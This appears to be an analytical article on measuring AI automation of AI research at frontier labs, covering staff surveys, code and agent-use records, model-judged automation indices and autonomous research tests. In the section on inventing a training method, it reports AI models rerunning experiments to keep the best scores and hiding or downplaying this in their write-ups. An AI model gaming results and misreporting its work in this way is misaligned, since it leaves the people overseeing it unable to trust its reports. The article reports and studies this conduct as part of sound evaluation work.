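Outside estimates are lower too. Greenblatt guessed about 1.55, with low confidence, and thought that Anthropic employees who had thought about it in some detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa calculated from the growth in Anthropic's code that coding agents alone probably multiplied researchers' output by about 2.5. Neither measured the gain directly. The true gain was probably well below 4, but nobody has shown whether it was closer to 1.5 or to 3. Even a true fourfold gain would have sped up the lab's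 overall progress by much less.

The typical answer in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.5x in August 2025 to 2x in February 2026 and 4x a month later. Better models probably explain some of that increase. But the figures aren't a reliable trend, because Anthropic changed who it surveyed and how many people it surveyed each time, and the first figure is a mean while the other two are medians.

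### Using a survey to rule out a danger

Anthropic has also surveyed staff on the harder question of whether a model could replace a researcher. It used the answers in its February 2026 risk report, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, but thought the survey did little to support that conclusion.

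The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR considered this a significant flaw, because a 45% chance would not justify calling the risk very low.

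METR also doubted that employees could estimate such probabilities accurately, especially for a model they had not used much. Its more basic objection was that asking only about full replacement would miss the effects of partial automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even though people still chose the direction.

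The wording may have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and its first line described employees' answers as a main input in ruling that level in or out. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated both the framing and the small sample of 16 as minor problems. But even if 16 employees chosen at random all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of the whole staff could disagree, at the 95% confidence level.

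At first, five of the 16 chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It warned that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer when someone follows up in person. Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, so any corrections could only make the model look less capable.

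One of the five participants never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field.

Anthropic agreed to revise the report in response to some of these objections. METR expected the revised version to make clear that one respondent had not directly answered, and to describe the assumed improvements in tools as "modest", as the survey had. METR removed those two objections from its updated review but kept the others, including those about the answer options, the framing and the follow-ups.

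For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic asked 18 people and published their first answers without following up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6. Readers can judge that for themselves from the published answers, though the group was still very small.

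### A survey that a lab could use

The questions below adapt METR's and try to fix the problems described above. Many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue, so the list is short.

1. For how many weeks have you used the new model, and in what share of your working hours?
2. Think of everything you did last month. With no AI at all, how many months would you have needed to advance the lab's research by the same amount?
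3. With no AI, what fraction of that research progress would you have made in the month?
4. How many months would you have needed with the previous model?
5. How many hours did last month's tasks take, and how many would the same tasks have taken without AI?
6. How many hours did you spend on work that you would not have done without AI? How many hours of your usual work was it worth?
7. What do you expect your answer to question 2 to be a year from now?
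8. Describe one task where AI helped a lot and one where it cost you time, with links to the work.

Question 2 estimates researcher uplift, and question 3 checks it. Someone who answers 3 months to question 2 and 60% to question 3 has probably misunderstood one of them, because the first answer implies a gain of 3 and the second a gain of 1.67. The lab should send the same written clarification to everyone, not only to those whose answers look wrong, and publish the results from before and after the clarification. Question 6 should reveal Cadillac tasks, and the links in question 8 let someone inspect the work behind very high claims, as METR did.

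A lab that also wants to know whether a model could replace a researcher should let people give any percentage, as METR suggests. METR also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how much access respondents had to the model and for how long.

METR suggests asking managers and productivity researchers rather than individual staff. They are closer to decisions about whether AI tools justify their cost, so they may have a more realistic view of the tools' value. This is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, and managers may want to defend what they have spent. Managers and staff can also be describing different things. In February 2026, when the 16 employees reported a median gain of 100%, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%. Amodei may have meant the pace of the whole company,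 in which case the two figures do not conflict.

Greenblatt would rather question employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative group. He would also prefer an outside organisation to run the same survey at every lab. A lab could combine these suggestions by asking managers about their teams, asking a random sample of staff about themselves, and reporting the two sets of answers separately. An outside organisation could hold the respondents' names, so that employees can answer frankly and still be contacted again.

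The first weeks after a new model arrives are a poor time to survey staff. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. A sensible schedule would be to survey staff just before a new model arrives, again two months later, and every three months after that, using the same wording each time.

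METR wants to return to the same participants and compare their predictions with their later reports. If people who expected a gain of 2.5 by March 2027 report 1.5 that month, their forecasts were too optimistic. But if they report 2.5, they may only be repeating the same misjudgement. To find out, a lab would have to measure the gain for some of them, for example in a small randomised trial soon after they answer.

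## Read the records of AI use and output

Surveys depend on what people remember and believe, but a lab's computers log what people and agents do, including agent sessions, code changes and experiments. These records cover most of the staff and can go back years, and labs draw many of their published figures about internal use from them. But they show only what happened, so they can't show by themselves what the lab would have achieved without AI.

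The records fall into four kinds:

| Kind of record | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI people use | Hours that agents run | Whether staff have adopted AI, and how fast use is growing | Whether the agents did anything useful |
| How much the lab produces | Code merged per engineer | Whether activity has risen | What the extra output is worth, and how much of it AI caused |
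| How often the AI succeeds | Share of sessions in which an agent completes the task | Which kinds of work people can hand over | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Who leads the work | Share of work that AI does from a high-level request | How the division of labour is changing | Whether the lab is faster or better as a result |

### How much AI people use

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 measures use. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work. The total includes agents running in parallel and agents started by other agents. Before June, agents in the research organisation ran for less total time than people worked, so the ratio more than tripled over the summer.

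Running time rises when agents do more work, but also when they work more slowly. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, the same work would take 1.55 agent-workdays, and use would appear to have halved.

Agent use also varies widely between people, which the average doesn't show. The median researcher by agent use used more than $600 of computing a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI. If nine out of ten researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of one workday per day and the other ran them for 22, the average would be 3.1 workdays, though nobody's use would be close to that. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

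*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for Anthropic, where by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. That figure covers the whole company but only interactive agents, whereas OpenAI's covers one part of the company and most agent use there, so we can't conclude from them that Anthropic gets twice as much from agents as OpenAI does.

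An hour of agent time can also include a lot of waiting. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write. Staff have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents, which also takes time.

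Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that agents spend more time waiting for people than working, but objects that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping them busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, because a waiting agent probably costs the lab little, while a researcher who stops work on a hard problem to answer it may lose more time than the agent saves. A lab that tried to maximise the hours its agents work could therefore make its researchers less productive.

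Low use is more informative than high use, because people can't gain much from a tool they rarely use. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents, so agents probably hadn't changed most researchers' output much. Heavy use later in the year makes a large gain possible but doesn't establish one.

### How much the lab produces

Anthropic has published several years of figures on its code output. Lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

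Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

Anthropic wrote that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. The same objection applies more strongly to the 45-fold figure. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as useful in three months. For comparison, METR estimated in October that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

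The share and the volume are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 80% of the code in the second quarter, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. If it wrote 90% in the third quarter, the other 10% would be 4.5 times the 2024 level. Engineers are surely not typing 4.5 times as much code as they did before they had agents, and one employee said in the spring that they had written no code for about five months.

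In its notes on the earlier figures, Anthropic says that its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and that the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generated automatically. Those files took nobody any effort, and they could account for some of the growth in volume.

A high share of AI-written code is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. If people wrote as much code as before and AI added nine times that amount, AI's share would be 90% and code output would be ten times as large. But Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers in that position would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Using code volume to estimate the gain to research requires an economic model with further assumptions.

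Experiments are closer than code to what a research lab wants. OpenAI's researchers set their August 2026 record even though the company had restricted some training after a security incident in July, but its larger computing supply probably explains part of the rise. OpenAI also averages over active experimenters only, so if people who run only an occasional experiment stop running any, the average goes up without anyone doing more.

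A drop in requests for help at OpenAI may be better evidence of a benefit. Researchers began posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that received those requests instead. When an agent answers a question well, it saves time for a colleague as well as for the person asking. But the number of posts doesn't show whether the agents' answers were right.

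Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This avoids the selection effect of comparing enthusiasts with colleagues who may always have been slower. But other changes in the same months could also have raised output, such as gaining experience or moving to a project that needs more code. Anthropic's sales staff also closed more deals per person, which is a real result, but growing demand for Claude would have produced some of that increase anyway.

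### How often the AI succeeds

Success rates measure the quality of the agents' work more directly. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. It reports that the share of successful sessions on the open-ended problems rose from 26% to 76% over the six months to May 2026. Claude judges the sessions, and counts one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

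OpenAI also uses an AI classifier, but its definition of success is looser, because it counts a task as a success even if a person had to intervene. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 on tasks of several lengths, with length estimated by how long a person would have taken. A person intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those interventions were presumably corrections, and Anthropic's judge would count a task that needed correcting as a failure. Suppose agents complete 80 out of 100 tasks, and a person has to correct them on 40 of those 80. The success rate is 80% if corrected tasks count as successes and 40% if they don't.

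OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier can't determine. This is reasonable, but those tasks are probably not typical. It is easier to tell whether a crashed job now runs than whether an analysis of an experiment was sound. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 48 of them succeed, a rate of 80%. If only half of the other 40 succeed, the rate for all 100 tasks is 68%.

Success rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. People learn which tasks to give it and how to describe them, and they may check its work less. If a user stops reading an agent's code, they will correct it less, which would tend to raise its success rate under Anthropic's definition. An error that escapes review also counts as a success unless the judge catches it. An evaluator should therefore compare the success rate with a record of how much of the agents' work people reviewed.

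Even with these problems, a rise from 26% to 76% is probably too large to come from changes in users' habits alone. It is good evidence that Claude became able to do many open-ended tasks it previously couldn't, but much weaker evidence of how much time this saved. The time saved by a completed session depends on what the person would have done instead.

### Who leads the work

Measuring who leads the work requires a list of its tasks. The standard source for other jobs is O\*NET, a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, but its entries are too broad for this purpose. For example, one task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything a lab does.

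Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list. It divides a lab's research into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Running training and tests, for example, includes watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times.

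OpenAI has used this list to classify the text its agents produce. In January 2026, most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, technical help and monitoring runs notably so, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the text. The amount of text understates the importance of planning, because a decision about which experiment to run might take one sentence and the code for it a thousand lines.

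Epoch AI therefore rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI does. Anthropic adopted this scale for its R&D Automation Index, which it published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The last column below shows the results for August 2026.

| Level | AI's role | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
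| 0 | None | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up | |
| 2 | Assists with parts of the task while a person drives | |
| 3 | Does large parts under close human direction | Over 64% |
| 4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises | About 26% |
| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement | None |

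In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic built the index:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, messages on the chat service Slack and other documents from July 2026, and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the most detailed level.
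3. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out the work in these categories.
4. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned a level from 0 to 5.

Sampling real records is much better than asking experts to list tasks from memory, because it picks up routine work they wouldn't think to mention. But the July records also include Cadillac tasks, which raise the share of AI-led work even if the lab's important work is no more automated than before.

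The meaning of 26% also depends on how an index weights the categories. If all 378 detailed categories counted equally, 26% would represent about 98 of them. That figure wouldn't show whether those 98 take up half of the staff's time or a twentieth, or how much they matter to the next model.

Part of the rise since February may be due to where the line falls between levels 3 and 4. A task moves from level 3 to level 4 if, for example, a person who used to approve each step now approves only the final result. If many tasks move in the same few months, the share that AI leads can jump from almost nothing to a quarter. The change in how people work is real, but it may be more gradual than that jump.

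The scale also measures how much control AI has over a task rather than how much it helps. Only the description of level 2 mentions meaningful speed-ups or improvements. If AI leads a task so badly that someone has to repeat it a month later, the task still belongs at level 4.

### A model that rates its own contribution

Epoch AI's ratings were made by people, and it calls them "quite subjective". In Anthropic's index, one Claude gathers the evidence about Claude's work and a separate Claude assigns the level. This separation prevents the judge from just repeating the first one's reasoning. But two models with similar training are likely to share blind spots, so the judge may accept the first one's mistakes.

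The records probably bias the ratings towards AI. An agent leaves a complete transcript, while a researcher may settle the key question in a conversation that nobody writes down. Agents at Anthropic also take part in Slack discussions, so Claude may have written some of the accounts it reads. If people use AI through tools that the sample doesn't cover, that biases the ratings the other way, but this effect is probably smaller at a company where agents are so common.

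Even a modest error rate could distort the index. Suppose Claude really led 10% of the work in August and another 80% was at level 3. If the judge wrongly rated one in five of the level 3 tasks as level 4, the index would rise by 16 percentage points to 26%.

The February result gives some reassurance that the judge doesn't often mistake ordinary assistance for leadership, since a judge that did would have put more than 1% of that month's work at level 4. This argument works only if Anthropic used the same judge and equally good evidence for both months. Even then, February is a limited test, because the judge is most likely to go wrong on tasks close to the line between levels 3 and 4, and August probably had far more of those.

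Another Anthropic test gives indirect evidence about Claude as a judge. Anthropic found 129 moments in research sessions where a person had taken a wrong turn, and had a Claude judge compare the person's next step with a model's suggestion. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

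So the judge doesn't simply favour AI. But it could see how each session turned out, which made its job much easier than working out from scattered messages who led a piece of work. The second test also can't show whether the remaining 20% were better ideas or the judge's mistakes.

Some labels are easier to verify because software independently records the same information, such as whether a session changed any files. In a study of Claude Code users, Anthropic checked a model's labels for sessions against data that its software had recorded automatically, and the two agreed more than 90% of the time on coding sessions. Labels for who led the work can't be checked this way because no software records that.

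Evaluators outside the large labs have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, but METR had only 34 known answers to check the model's estimates against. METR warned that the model might be less accurate on other tasks. METR also had trouble telling people's messages from model-written ones when one agent had started another, which could distort estimates of how much a person contributed.

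### Much more code, slightly more software

The best evidence of how far activity and results can diverge comes from outside the labs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, using data on when they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

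They compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many non-adopters in the adopter's own week were probably using AI privately. People also tend to adopt tools when they are busy, so the two developers had to be about equally active on the adoption date and over the 12 weeks before it.

The effect shrank at every step from writing code to releasing software. These are the estimated multiples for a developer who adopted all three kinds of tool:

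| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An evaluator would report a 180% increase based on commits alone, but a 30% increase based on releases. Lines of code, which Anthropic's eightfold and 45-fold figures measure, overstated the increase in releases the most.

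Demirer and colleagues think human work at the later stages holds back the gains. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide that it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model has a single stage, with both inputs equally important and set to 1 at the start:

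output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code coming in and H is human effort. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even if A were infinite, output would reach only 1.26. Raising A to 2.8 therefore gives almost all of the possible benefit, and only more or faster human work can raise output much further.

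More releases didn't lead to more use either. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to discover them.

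This study isn't a randomised trial, so anything else that changed for developers from one year to the next could affect the estimates. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and by checking that adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption. The differences between stages are also more convincing than any single estimate, because most biases that inflated the number of commits would inflate releases as well. An exception is that big projects take time, so some software that developers began with agents may not have been released yet.

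The 30% figure doesn't apply directly to an AI lab. The study mostly covers public projects and leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which is most of what a research team writes. A lab also doesn't need to release an experiment or win users for it. But its research follows a similar sequence of steps: writing code, running an experiment, interpreting the result and adding a successful idea to a major training run. People still make most of the decisions in the later steps, so a lab should expect some of the same loss until its own measurements show otherwise.

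### Making the records more informative

A lab can report a result alongside each measure of its research activity, as Demirer and colleagues did for software. OpenAI, which describes its research as an effort to get improvements into its core models, could publish the number of improvements that reach a core training run each quarter next to the number of experiments. If experiments per person doubled and adopted improvements rose by a tenth, readers would know that most of the extra experiments had added little, or that a later step was holding them up.

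An evaluator can take a random sample of code changes three months after they were first reviewed and count how many are still in use, how many someone had to repair, and how many affected a research decision. This takes far less work than a controlled experiment and catches some of the errors missed in the first review.

Chan and colleagues also propose measuring how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on capital, such as computing, rather than on staff. Time records would show whether people who no longer write code now design experiments or mostly supervise agents. If the share spent on computing rises, higher output per researcher might reflect more chips for each one.

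To check a model's ratings, the lab should have people rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's answers. Staff who did the work know most about it, but they may also want to overstate their own part, so each item needs a second rater from another team. The evaluator can then correct the published share:

corrected share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of work that the model rated as AI-led, a is the fraction of that work where people agree, and b is the fraction of the remaining work that people think AI led. Suppose people re-rate 50 items from each group in Anthropic's index, agree on 40 of the 50 that Claude rated as AI-led, and think AI led 2 of the other 50. The corrected share would be 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.04, or about 24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 29%. That would be enough to confirm a large rise since February, and people would need to rate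 only 100 items rather than 15,000.

Definitions also need to stay the same from one report to the next. In June 2026 Anthropic explained that its 80% figure covered only code merged into production. It said its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more also included scripts and experimental code. A later figure of over 90% for "code contributions" could reflect a real increase, a broader definition or both. Even within *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic measures the eightfold rise against 2024 in one place and against 2021 to 2025 in another. Engineers were already merging more code in 2025, so the increase can't be eightfold against both.

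Model judges create a similar problem, because a lab will want to replace an old judge with a better one. The lab should keep a fixed set of past sessions and have every new judge rate them again. If the new judge finds a 70% success rate in sessions where the old one found 60%, ten points of any later increase may come from the change of judge. The lab should also rate old and new work against the same list of tasks, and report separately on tasks that have appeared since the list was made.

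Outsiders can't do most of this without access to the records. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, partly so that they can monitor figures like the automation index. The terms of access will affect how much readers can learn. In the October assessment, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

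## Test how much AI research a model can do by itself

Anyone can test a public model's research ability without seeing a lab's records. The evaluator gives the model an AI research task, leaves it to work alone and scores the result. This separates the model's ability from the skill of the people who normally guide it.

Such a test has four parts:

- A task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list existing tests that range from rerunning a published study to writing a new paper.
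- A scoring rule. Software can time a program or check an answer, but a person usually has to judge whether a finding is new and worth having.
- A human baseline. A score is hard to interpret unless skilled people have tried the same task. RE-Bench, for example, compares agents with human experts on seven engineering problems in machine learning.
- A budget of time, model use and chips. The winner can depend on it. METR points out that agents on RE-Bench in 2024 did better than people at small budgets but fell behind at large ones.

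The results can show which research tasks a lab could hand to a model and whether a new model can do more than the last one, but not how much the lab would gain. That depends on how long those tasks take people now and whether something else is delaying the work.

### Making training code faster

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

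The progress between the two models is real, because both started from the same code. But the size of the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement that code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison with a person is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't estimate how far a person would get in a week or report what the models' attempts cost.

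This is an easy kind of research for a model. It can change the code, time it and try again as often as its budget allows, and it learns within minutes whether a change worked. Labs can also train their models on automatic scores like this one, while training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. People had already done the parts that need judgement, by deciding that this code should be faster and writing the checks that define success. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules when Claude agents beat two human researchers on an AI safety problem.

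### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly with the 129 wrong turns mentioned earlier. These came from Claude Code sessions in the first three months of 2026, when Anthropic's researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Each model saw only the work up to the wrong turn and had to suggest a next step, which a Claude judge compared with the researcher's.

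The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was 64%. With 129 moments, the 95% intervals are roughly 42% to 60% and 56% to 72%, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Mythos Preview's score of 64% doesn't mean that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments where the researchers had done badly. Almost any different suggestion has a good chance of beating a known mistake. Where the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

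We can combine the two results to estimate how often the model's suggestion would be better than the researchers' choice. If researchers choose badly at one decision in five, the model's suggestion would be better at 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%, or about 29%, of decisions. It would be better at more than half only if researchers chose badly over two-thirds of the time. This estimate is crude because many real decisions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

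Even 29% could be valuable if researchers could tell which suggestions to follow. But the researchers presumably thought their wrong turns were reasonable at the time, so they might have rejected the better suggestions too.

The comparison also favored the model's suggestions, because the judge was told how the researcher's choice had gone wrong, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion and exposed its faults. A Claude judge may also miss the same flaws that Claude missed when making the suggestion. Anthropic could check for both biases by trying a random sample of the suggestions and seeing whether they solve the problem faster than the researchers' choices did.

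### Inventing a training method

Choosing one good step is much easier than completing a project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could each invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Each model had to develop a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training, with 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

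On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out improvements that broke the spirit of the task, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved its gain by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. For example, if a method does nothing and its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out entirely. A lab using these models would have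 to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its results, so coming up with ideas wasn't the only difficulty. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments.

The test sets a high bar, though, because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and most attempts to invent a training method probably fail, whether by people or models. Epoch AI has no result for a typical researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours, who might also fall well short. It has also tried only one method so far, so the 15% could be quite different for another.

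### Answering an open question

Many research questions have no score for a model to improve. One way to test models on these questions is to submit AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Kirgis and colleagues think acceptance is weak evidence. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each of ten poor papers has a 10% chance of being accepted by luck, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 65%.

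Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded its work as conference reviewers would. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for chips, and web access. It couldn't look up the answers because nobody had published them.

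The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as substantive findings.

The agents also had trouble changing their approach. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no fundamental changes after that. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished hours early and spent less than half of their model budget, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

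Different agent software might fix some of these failures, for example by making the agent keep working. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all of them again. The study's more serious limits are that it covered only two papers and that the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. These biases could explain a slightly low score, but probably not two clear rejections.

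METR had a similar experience with a task closer to safety work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

### What a person would do for the same money

Most of these tests score the model but don't show whether the lab would have done better to pay a person. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for that comparison called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

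METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR's method had four steps:

1. Estimate what people charge for progress. Two leading contestants recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%. Combining this with a model's estimates for other improvements, METR arrived at about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.
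2. Run each agent from a record set in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 over five days on the model and the chips for its experiments.
3. Rerun every claimed improvement at least 40 times to remove the effect of luck.
4. Find the budget at which the agent's progress falls to what people would have achieved for the same money.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with total savings of about 1.5%, which people would have achieved for about $3,750.

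These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost is probably above $2,500. METR left out the roughly 500 hours that one contestant had also spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. It also left out the cost of the chips people used, but counted the agents' chips, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Correcting either omission would raise the agents' horizons.

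But some of the agents' improvements were not worth having. The contest's maintainer would accept changes that account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's savings and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Several of the rejected changes worked only for this exact target. One of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way to load data, was the kind of improvement people often contribute.

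A lab that finds an agent cheaper than a person for the first $3,000 can't get another $3,000 of progress just by running it again. METR attributes this to agents finding only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly repeats the first one's search. The horizon can also overstate the benefit. For example, an agent that finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then nothing more could have a horizon of $2,500, but it would have saved the lab only $2,000.

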